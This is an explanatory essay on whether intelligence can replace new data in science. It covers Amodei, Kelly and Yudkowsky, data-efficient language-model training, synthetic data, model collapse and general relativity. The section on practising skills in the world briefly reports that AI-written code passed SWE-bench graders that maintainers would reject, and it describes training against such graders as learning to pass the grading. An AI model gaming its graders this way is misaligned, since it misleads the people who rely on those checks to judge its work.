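# Whether greater intelligence can substitute for new empirical data in science

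## The question, the main positions and the terms

Scientists learn by making observations and by reasoning about them, and each can partly replace the other. A careful analysis of a hundred patients can show what a crude analysis would need several hundred to show, and a well-tested theory can make an experiment unnecessary. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long discussed how far this substitution can go. The question now also matters for forecasts about AI, which does a growing share of scientific reasoning. Some people expect AI to bring very fast progress in medicine, while others expect it to run short of data.

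Suppose a reasoner far more capable than any human scientist receives every existing record on Alzheimer's disease, including the papers, trial results, genome sequences, brain scans and hospital files. It can think for as long as it likes but cannot collect new data, meaning observations or experimental results that did not exist when someone asked the question. It might find a treatment that works, or it might produce a very good list of experiments that somebody still has to run.

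### Thinkism and the replies to it

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argues that greater intelligence would still need new experiments. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he used the term "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence will solve a problem by itself. He argued that nobody could work out how the human body functions by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks, because cells metabolise at their own pace. Simulating cells would not avoid this delay, in his view, because the simulations would have to be checked against real cells.

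The argument that the data do not exist is separate from the argument that data arrive slowly, and it is possible to accept one without the other.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, is mostly about the first. People have often had everything they needed for a discovery and failed to make it. The ancient Greeks and Romans, for example, had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. A higher intelligence might therefore need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. The reply also cites a study in which half the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven, about 168 bits of information. This example proves less than it seems to, because the respondents had already seen Napoleon and many thousands of other faces, and needed the 168 bits only to pick him out from the faces they knew. Somebody who had never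 seen his portrait could not have learned his face from those pixels.

*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes a more radical position. One commenter observed that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, and asked what experiments are for, in principle, once physicists have those laws, apart from saving computation. Others answered that biology consists largely of contingent facts. The laws describe how things change but don't specify the starting conditions, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would still have to find out what a dog is. This answer seems right for diseases. Even the claim that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a falling apple concerns a very simple law, and a liver is far more complex.

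### Amodei's limiting factors and the "virtual biologist"

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, stands between these camps. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and he listed five factors that limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. One is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Another is the speed of the outside world, which is Kelly's point about cells. A third is intrinsic complexity, since some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. The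 last two are human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a similar answer about particle physics in Cleo Abram's interview *Sam Altman shows me GPT-5 and what's next*. He guessed that harder thinking about existing data would bring some progress, but that the big advances would require new machines and experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, and Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a similar intuition into economic models. Both treat intelligence and the other inputs to research or production as complements, so the gain from adding intelligence levels off while the others stay fixed.

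Amodei thinks biological data is lacking in quality more than in quantity. Measurements are noisy, and few of them isolate one effect from the thousands of other processes in a cell. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty wrote that nobody really knows whether a gene moved from the plant *Arabidopsis* into the bacterium *E. coli* will produce a working protein until someone tries it in the laboratory. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet the function of hundreds of its genes is still unknown.

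Amodei's forecast is bold all the same. Once AI exceeds Nobel laureates across most fields and can run as millions of copies, he expects biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living systems, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. He gives three reasons for thinking that intelligence is what limits them:

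- A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not a long random search.
- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to see that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects often began as scrappy afterthoughts, without massive funding.

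This evidence is only suggestive. Researchers who succeed once also get better laboratories and better students, which could explain their repeated successes. And biologists spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria, so the delay was not purely a failure to think. Amodei's list of great discoveries includes treatments, such as mRNA vaccines, and ideas, such as the germ theory of disease, but it also includes ways of producing new data, such as microscopes, genome sequencing and the control of neurons with light. Greater intelligence could therefore help a great deal in inventing instruments even if thinking without them achieves very little.

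Amodei addresses the standard objection that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that his critics have the wrong picture of AI and should imagine a "virtual biologist" who designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. This is a good reply about the pace of biology, but it does not answer the question about the Alzheimer's records, where the reasoner is not allowed to run experiments.

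Let *N* be the number of observations that a question requires, and *r* the number that laboratories can make in a year. Collecting them takes *N*/*r* years. Substituting intelligence for data means lowering *N*, whereas a virtual biologist mainly raises *r*, by running more experiments in parallel and wasting less time between them. It would also lower *N*, since well-chosen experiments yield more information, as Amodei mentions in a note. But he also holds that researchers must repeat experiments some irreducible number of times to learn what nobody can deduce. Where experiments can run in parallel, raising *r* tenfold would make collection ten times faster without changing *N*.

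Laboratories have since acted in line with this reading. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and executed 36,000 experiments in a closed loop on Ginkgo Bioworks' automated equipment. NTI still lists data as a critical bottleneck. Anthropic is hiring biologists and building its own laboratories, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026). It would have less use for them if it expected reasoning to replace experiments.

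By June 2026 Amodei was claiming more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace steps in drug testing that used to require slow experiments, including some animal toxicology, dose selection and some recruitment of control patients. This is substitution in the strict sense. He offered no measurements, and neither did the anonymous biologist who objected, in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, that such work depends on slow sampling from real biology. The biologist added that drug companies have already considered simulated controls and find them hard to construct and less convincing than randomisation.

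### Substitution as an exchange rate

Substitution can be measured by comparing the number of observations that an old analysis and a better one need to reach the same accuracy. The ratio of the first number to the second is the exchange rate between intelligence and data. *Think Twice* gives a hypothetical example in which ten experiments replace a thousand, a rate of a hundred to one.

The simplest case is an average. If individual measurements scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ, and there are *n* independent measurements, the average has a typical error, called the standard error, of

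SE = σ / √n

Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure by an amount that varies between patients with a standard deviation of 12 units. With 100 patients the standard error is 12/10, or 1.2 units. Halving it to 0.6 takes 400 patients, and cutting it to 0.12 takes 10,000. Precision gets expensive quickly. (The formula also lies behind Amodei's remark that strong drugs need smaller trials, since a large effect stands out even when the standard error is large.)

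A better analyst notices that age and starting blood pressure account for three quarters of the variance in response, and knows how those traits are distributed in the population. Adjusting for them reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 12 to 6, so 100 patients give a standard error of 0.6. Without the adjustment, the same precision would require 400 patients. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size.

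An analyst who can explain a share *R*² of the variance multiplies the effective sample size by 1/(1 − *R*²), so explaining half the variance doubles it. A hundredfold gain would require explaining 99 per cent of the variance, which even the cleverest analyst cannot do if the recorded traits do not contain the information. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, summarises the general idea: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound."

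The data-processing inequality is a precise version of the bound from information theory. No calculation on a dataset can produce a result that contains more information about an unknown quantity than the dataset did. A calculation can still recover information that earlier analysts missed, or combine the dataset with knowledge from elsewhere, and there is often a good deal of both.

### Four routes

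Researchers can try to make progress without new data in four main ways. One is to improve sample efficiency, as the blood-pressure analyst did. Sample efficiency is how much a method learns from a given number of observations. Another is reanalysis, a new analysis of existing data, often to answer a question the original collectors did not have in mind.

They can also use theory, which is one form of prior knowledge, meaning what people know or assume before they examine the data. A good theory leaves only a few numbers to work out from data. Newtonian mechanics describes a planet's path around the Sun with six numbers. Each sighting of the planet gives two angles, so three well-spaced sightings are in principle enough to determine the path. Without the theory, an astronomer could record thousands of positions and still be unable to predict where the planet will be next year.

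Bayes' rule describes how prior knowledge and data combine. It multiplies how plausible each explanation was beforehand by how probable that explanation made the observations. If two explanations start out equally plausible, and each observation is twice as probable under the true one, ten observations raise the odds in its favour to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. A reasoner whose background knowledge justified those odds at the outset needs ten fewer observations, but one who began with odds of a thousand to one against the true explanation needs ten observations to get back to even.

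The remaining route is synthetic data, which a model or simulation produces in place of measurement. Engineers can run a slow, trustworthy simulation many times and train a fast model on the output. This transfers knowledge already in the simulation to the fast model, and can make that knowledge far easier to use. The data-processing inequality implies that it adds no information about the world beyond the measurements and assumptions that went into the simulation.

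### Four kinds of shortage

How well any of these routes works depends on what is missing. There may be too few observations. In that case the standard error applies, and one can hope to measure how many additional observations a better method or a better theory can replace.

There may also be many observations but none from the relevant conditions. A dosing study in adults, however large, contains no data on newborns. Predicting what happens outside the conditions in which the data were collected is called extrapolation. It is difficult because two curves can agree throughout the range of the data and diverge outside it. Amodei's particle physicists face this problem. If two theories predict the same results at every energy that existing accelerators can reach, each observation is equally probable under both, so by Bayes' rule the observations don't change the odds between them. Theory may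 still help if there are independent reasons to trust one of the curves.

Data can also be of the wrong kind to reveal a cause. For example, suppose that half of the 2,000 people in a set of records have a high level of some protein in their blood. Of the 1,000 with high levels, 300 develop a disease; of the 1,000 with low levels, 100 do. The protein might damage tissue and raise the risk from 10 to 30 per cent. Or the protein might be harmless, and a gene that half the people carry might raise the protein level and separately damage the tissue. Both explanations would produce identical records of protein and disease, but they predict different results from a drug that brings everyone's protein down to the low level. The number of cases would fall from 400 to 200 if the protein does the damage, and stay at 400 if the gene does.

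Two million such records would be no better than 2,000 at showing which story is right. This is a failure of identification, which concerns whether an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could settle a question. The exchange rate has no meaning here, because no number of observations of this kind is enough. Researchers need a different kind of observation, such as a trial of the drug, or an assumption from outside the data that rules one story out. A more intelligent analyst may notice sooner that both stories fit, or may find an old dataset in which somebody happened to vary the protein alone.

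Finally, some outcomes are inherently unpredictable. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. Human lives are also hard to predict. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict how the lives of participants in a long-running study of families would turn out. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why this was so hard. They divided the error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error arises when an algorithm fails to find a pattern in the data, and a better algorithm or more cases can reduce it. Irreducible error comes from events that can't be predicted from the recorded facts. Lundberg's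 example in Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* is the death of a parent, which no computational method could predict from a factor like family income.

Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, objects to drawing a fixed line between reducible and irreducible error, because the line depends on what researchers have measured so far. A parent's death looks like pure chance in a dataset of incomes and school grades. It may look less random if the dataset also includes the parent's medical history, but researchers would have to collect that history first.

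## Language models trained on a fixed amount of text

AI training is one of the few areas where researchers have measured the exchange rate between computation and data directly. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it did not train on, so lower is better. To find the exchange rate, researchers hold the training text fixed, spend more computation on it and record the loss. Then they work out how much text an ordinary method would have needed to do as well. If a new method gets from *D* tokens what the ordinary method gets from *D*′, its data efficiency is

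*D*′ / *D*

A figure of 5 means that 200 million tokens do the work of a billion.

AI developers care about this ratio because they are gaining computing power much faster than text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for the main stage of training grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by 3 per cent.

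### Repeating the text

The simplest way to use more computation is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) tested this. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), about four passes over the text were nearly as good as fresh text, useful gains continued until roughly 16 passes, and gains stopped at around 40.

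*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) sets out the simplest formula for this decline. If *n* tokens count in full on the first pass, they count as *n*δ on the second and *n*δ² on the third, where δ is less than one. Unlimited passes are then worth

*n* + *n*δ + *n*δ² + … = *n* / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.9, for example, endless repetition would be worth ten times the original text and never more.

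Both *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* and Kim and colleagues found that the loss rises again after too many passes instead of levelling off, because the model overfits: it starts to memorise accidental details of the particular text. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the damage grows faster than the number of repeats and is worse for large models and small datasets.

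### Regularisation, ensembles and distillation

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. Their baseline used the best number of passes over the text and the best model size, and reached a loss of 3.75. A model with that loss is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely ones.

They first improved the regularisation, which means discouraging the model from overfitting. Their method, weight decay, keeps pulling the numbers inside the model towards zero, so that only patterns with repeated support in the text survive. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, bigger models did better again, and the loss followed the curve

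loss = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. As *N* grows the first term vanishes, so the team estimated that even an infinitely large single model would not get below 3.43.

Next they trained ensembles, in which several models start from different random settings, learn from the same text and have their predictions averaged. The models pick up somewhat different patterns, so their errors partly cancel. Three fairly small models together had a lower loss than the estimated limit for one infinitely large model. For an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models, the estimated loss was 3.17, equivalent to a choice among about 24 tokens.

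| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that limit | Data efficiency of the best models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| With stronger regularisation | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| With ensembles as well | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The 3.75-fold gain is the safer figure because the team trained those models, five of them with 1.4 billion parameters each. The 5.17-fold gain comes from fitting curves to the estimated end points of other curves. The advantage persisted in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but commercial models train on trillions.

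An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, so the team also tried distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". They trained a single model, an eighth of the ensemble's total size, on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble's eight models. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from learning more from the text and did not require a huge final model.

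Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, report a much larger data efficiency of 12.9 from 100 million tokens. They saved hundreds of versions of a model from a few long training runs, trained each version partly to match the one before it, and combined them using weights chosen on separate text. The final loss was 2.987, which a set of reference models would have needed about 1,287 million tokens to reach.

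However, those reference models were much weaker than Kim's baseline. Four ordinary passes with the team's own model score about 4 on the same scale, so everything else contributed a factor of roughly 3, close to what Kim's team measured. Returns were also falling, as going from 256 total passes to 960 raised the multiple only from 12.0 to 12.9.

Other methods may add to these gains. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports improvements from better regularisation and cites evidence that hiding random parts of the input makes repeated text more useful. None of the measured rates is near the hypothetical hundred to one in *Think Twice*, but they describe particular methods on small models and are not upper limits. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a leading model is trained on, although they also see, touch and ask questions.

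### Synthetic text and the limit on what it can add

Developers can also use computation to generate more training text. They give a model a document, ask it to rephrase or discuss the contents, and train on the result alongside the original. The new text contains no new observations, so it is not obvious why this should work.

The data-processing inequality makes the difficulty precise. Let *X* be the facts about the world that matter, *D* the dataset, *K* the prior knowledge of the model that does the writing, and *Z* anything computed from *D* and *K*. Mutual information, written *I*, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

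*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*, *K*)

This is the limit described earlier, except that the writing model's prior knowledge now counts alongside the dataset. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof for the case without *K*. The information that *D* and *Z* jointly carry about *X* can be split in two ways:

*I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*)

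The bar means "given". *Z* is calculated from *D*, so once *D* is known, *Z* adds nothing about *X*, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) is at most *I*(*X*; *D*). Adding random numbers to the calculation doesn't change this, because they carry no information about *X*.

The prior knowledge *K* is easy to overlook. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents 32 times, and measured a data efficiency of 1.48. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece led to the next raised it to 1.80. But the model that generated the new text, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had already been trained on vastly more text. The team argues that this model's prior knowledge does not explain the whole gain, though they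 did not test a model trained only on the original documents in its place.

Yang (2026), in the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, tested more directly whether rearranging a text helps. Yang chose 265 articles and short books, obscure enough that GPT-4 answered only 51 per cent of four-choice questions about them correctly from memory. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, scored 39.5 per cent, and training it on the documents themselves lowered its score slightly. Yang then used GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in each document and to write passages about how two or three of them were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million.

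After training on the synthetic passages, the smaller model scored 56.2 per cent without access to the original documents. Without that training, it scored 60.4 per cent when it could look up relevant extracts, so the synthetic text provided about four fifths of the benefit of access to the documents. Training on plain paraphrases helped much less. Yang also replaced GPT-4 with a model about as capable as the one being trained. Scores were lower, but adding more synthetic text raised them at the same rate as before, which suggests that GPT-4's knowledge was not the main cause of the improvement.

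Yang's explanation is that the new passages state what the originals only imply. One chapter may connect a doctor with a hospital, and another may connect the hospital with a fire. A model trained on the book can learn both links and still fail to connect the doctor with the fire. A new passage about the doctor and the fire states that connection. In Yang's mathematical version of this idea, accuracy eventually stops improving because the source supports a limited number of connections.

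This is consistent with the inequality, which describes what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract from data. Real learners miss a great deal. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can take from data, and shows that computation can increase that amount. In the experiments, language models were trained to predict how rows of black and white cells would change under fixed rules. One rule produced a pattern so simple that there was little to learn. Another produced results that looked random, and the models learned nothing useful. A third produced patterns that the models gradually learned to recognise. All three rules are equally short, so the value of synthetic data depends heavily on the process that generates it.

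A model can also get some of this benefit without a stronger model's help. In another of Yang's experiments, a model used pairs of similar documents in its own training text to learn to write one document from the other, and then produced new documents to train on. In question answering, a model with 3 billion parameters achieved 43 per cent of the improvement available from 20 times as much real text, and one with 6 billion achieved 58 per cent.

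### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models can also deteriorate when each generation learns from text that the previous one wrote. Rare patterns disappear first. If a phrase occurs in one sentence in a thousand, a sample of a thousand sentences will miss it about 37 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Each generation's mistakes also become part of the next generation's training data.

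Li and colleagues saw something similar in a model that judged whether answers met a user's requirements. They trained it repeatedly on its own past judgements and showed it the same answers each time. It became steadily harsher until it rejected nearly everything, although each round of criticism looked plausible.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that the damage depends on discarding the real data, and that keeping it in the mixture can prevent collapse. Later results support this. In the 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues, a student trained on both the original text and the output of a teacher of the same size outperformed its teacher. Mandal and colleagues found that their ensemble got worse when they stopped training each version to match its predecessor. The teacher's output helps because it gives probabilities for many possible next words, whereas the original text shows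 only the one that occurred. Model collapse is therefore a danger when synthetic data replaces observations, but it is a weak argument against using the two together.

### Go, mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

Computation can do far more where a fixed rule scores every attempt. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, became better at Go than any human player without learning from human games. It played against itself, and the rules determined who had won. Each finished game gave it reliable new evidence about which moves work, and it could play as many games as its computers allowed.

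Li and colleagues account for such cases by adding a term to the inequality. If *S* stands for the verdicts of an outside checker, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *D*)

The last term is the information in the verdicts that was not in the dataset. The rules of Go determine which positions are winning, so players lack only the computation needed to identify them.

Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the Understanding AI newsletter's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities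 certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Settling the question required no new observations. Checking more cases by computer might have refuted the hypothesis but could never have proved it, because it covers infinitely many cases. The axioms of mathematics already implied the answer, but for 167 years nobody had found the reasoning to derive it. This is about as pure a case as possible of intelligence succeeding without new data. It is much weaker evidence about what intelligence alone could achieve for Alzheimer's disease, where the only reliable way to test a proposed treatment is to give it to patients.

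### Skills that need practice in the world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre will remain poor at most skills, however efficiently they learn, because most skills have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. People and machines become good at what they practise, and for most tasks the written record contains descriptions and advice but few actual attempts. Even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency does not help if there are no relevant observations. Reed thinks simulation would not fill the gap because some of the information, such as what customers will choose, does not exist yet.

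Automatic grading can also reward the wrong thing. Reed mentions that on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written changes that the automatic graders accepted. A system that practised against those graders would partly be learning to pass the grading rather than to write code that maintainers would accept.

This objection's arithmetic is right. Nearly all the multiples above measure how well a model predicts the kind of text it trained on, and none shows computation making up for a missing kind of data. But relevant data is seldom completely absent. Yang reports that 1,000 worked problems were enough to turn a general language model into a competitive reasoning model, because earlier training had already provided most of the ability. Mathematics is a favourable example, since a written solution records somebody doing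 the task, but the result still shows that broad training can greatly reduce the practice a new skill requires.

One of Reed's own examples also counts against Reed's argument. Reed observes that language models have read plenty of strategy advice about the card game Dominion without becoming good players. But Dominion has fixed rules, so a model could practise by playing itself millions of times, with no new data from the outside world. Twilight Imperium, a board game Reed also discusses, supports the argument better because much depends on alliances with other people, and self-play would not reveal how those people bargain.

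Reed considers whether an AI could leave the data centre knowing little about a task but able to learn it almost at once, and doubts that anyone could develop such an ability without testing it on a wide range of real problems. The results of Kim and colleagues are some evidence against this. They chose their methods by the loss on web text and did not look at other tests until the end, yet their best ensemble scored about 9 per cent higher on science and common-sense questions than their best model without the new methods. Repetition and ensembles also helped when they trained a model further on mathematical text. A way of learning developed on one kind of data can evidently work on another, although all the data here was text. Even if the same held for physical and social skills, a task that now takes 1,000 attempts to learn would still take 100 after a tenfold gain in efficiency, and somebody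 would have to make those attempts in the world.

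## Physics: reaching general relativity from little evidence

Physicists have predicted something new from little data several times. The most famous example is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Isaac Newton's older theory describes gravity as a force between masses, whereas Einstein's describes it as the curving of space and time by matter and energy. The two theories agree almost perfectly in everyday conditions, so the evidence that distinguishes them comes from very small effects.

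### Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's law predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin looked there in September 1846 and found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted place.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and the gravity of the known planets explains only part of this shift. By modern measurements, the unexplained part is 43 arcseconds per century, which takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan. They searched for it for decades but never confirmed a sighting.

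Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy in 1915 without a new planet. It predicts that each orbit turns by an extra angle of

6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)]

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.104 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

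Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to fit Mercury, whereas Le Verrier could choose Vulcan's mass and distance to produce almost any figure. If the hidden-planet theory made every whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100 equally likely, it would give the measured figure a probability of 1 in 100, while relativity gave it a probability close to 1. By Bayes' rule, the match would then multiply the odds in favour of relativity over the hidden planet by about 100.

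Le Verrier trusted Newton's law and inferred a hidden mass for both Uranus and Mercury, which was sensible for Mercury after the discovery of Neptune. A cleverer astronomer in 1859 might also have considered a different law of gravity, but Mercury's 43 arcseconds alone could not have shown which explanation to believe. Astronomers learned from telescope observations that Le Verrier's reasoning had worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury.

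### The evidence Einstein had

The AI researcher Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, reviews what Einstein had to work with when he began in 1907. There were four main pieces of evidence:

- Bodies of different mass fall at the same rate. Newton had checked this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later checked it to one part in a billion.
- The speed of light does not change with the Earth's motion, as Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, explained this, but it conflicted with Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance.
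- Newton's law was extremely accurate, so any replacement had to give almost the same answers where gravity is weak.
- Mercury's orbit had its small unexplained movement.

Einstein first noticed that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. Conversely, someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor together, as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, and so he treated the fact that all objects fall at the same rate as a principle rather than a coincidence.

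Einstein took until 1915 to turn this idea into equations, partly because of an error of reasoning. In 1912 and 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to find the mistake. He needed no new observations in that time, so a better reasoner could have had the theory in 1913. He could also check his work against the old measurements of Mercury's orbit. The theory he and Grossmann published in 1913 failed to explain the orbit, and on 18 November 1915 he announced that his new equations did. He published their final form a week later.

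General relativity would have seemed much less plausible in 1900 than in 1915, by a measure that Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Coherence Principle* for scoring theories before anyone tests them. They multiply a theory's prior plausibility by about 0.37 for each rule of physics established at the time that it breaks without independent justification. General relativity broke four of the rules of 1900, including absolute time and flat space, which cut its plausibility to about 1 in 55 relative to a theory that broke none. By 1915 special relativity had replaced those rules. Newton's gravity then broke at least two rules and general relativity broke none, so the odds favoured general relativity by about seven to one, before considering the evidence from Mercury's orbit.

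The exact odds mean little, since Jimenez and colleagues chose the rules knowing who had won, and the penalty for each rule is a rough guess. The reversal between 1900 and 1915 is more informative. It happened because special relativity changed the rules, and the support for special relativity came largely from experiments on light and electricity. Einstein needed few new observations because he could build on the many already made.

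The 1919 eclipse then tested the theory on an effect nobody had measured, the bending of starlight by the Sun. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's theory gives if light consists of particles. Astronomers could see stars close to the Sun only during a total eclipse, and the British expeditions reported a result in line with Einstein's figure. In 1911 Einstein had predicted only about half that amount, because he had the principle about acceleration but had not yet included the curvature of space. A German expedition planned to measure the bending during the 1914 eclipse, but war broke out first. If it had succeeded, it would probably have shown that the 1911 prediction was wrong.

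### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded LessWrong, has made a far stronger claim about how little evidence relativity requires. In a 2008 short story quoted in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, he wrote that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule and watching through a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be under direct consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He added that the superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. His reasons were that the laws of physics are not very complicated in absolute terms, and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it.

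Two frames give only a speed, so measuring acceleration takes at least three. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple moves about 11 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If each pixel covers a millimetre, three frames give the acceleration to within roughly 10 per cent. Checking whether the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame.

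#### Solomonoff induction

The best formal argument for Yudkowsky's view comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the observations, with a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of the rest. This is Bayes' rule with a prior that favours simple explanations.

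Solomonoff proved that this method learns extremely quickly if the world follows a short program. Suppose that the true program is *K* bits long and involves no chance. Its weight is 2^(−*K*) from the start and its predictions are always right, so the probability that the whole collection gives to the actual sequence of observations can never fall below 2^(−*K*). Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, that running probability at least halves. This can happen at most *K* times, however long the observations continue. If chance is involved, a similar bound applies to the total expected squared error:

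total expected squared error ≤ (*K* ln 2) / 2

One of Yudkowsky's defenders guessed that the fundamental laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte. A few photographs can contain megabytes, so by this count three frames hold many times the information needed to specify the laws.

The argument has serious gaps, even apart from the fact that no computer can run the full method. The true program has to reproduce the pixels, so it must specify the camera, the apple, the light and everything else in view as well as the laws. These details could take far more bits than the laws do. The bound also limits only prediction errors and doesn't guarantee that the method settles on the right law. If Newton's theory and Einstein's lead to the same pixels, the method can predict every frame correctly without ever determining which theory is true. Every computable theory that fits the data has some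 weight, so relativity would count as a hypothesis before the first frame arrived. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore interesting only if relativity would have enough weight to stand out from countless rivals.

#### The reply to Yudkowsky

Titotal, the pseudonymous computational physicist whose essay quotes Yudkowsky, accepts that the first frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. Two frames of an apple turning slightly might reveal that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and a third could suggest acceleration. After that the frames become repetitive, and the twenty-first adds little to the first twenty.

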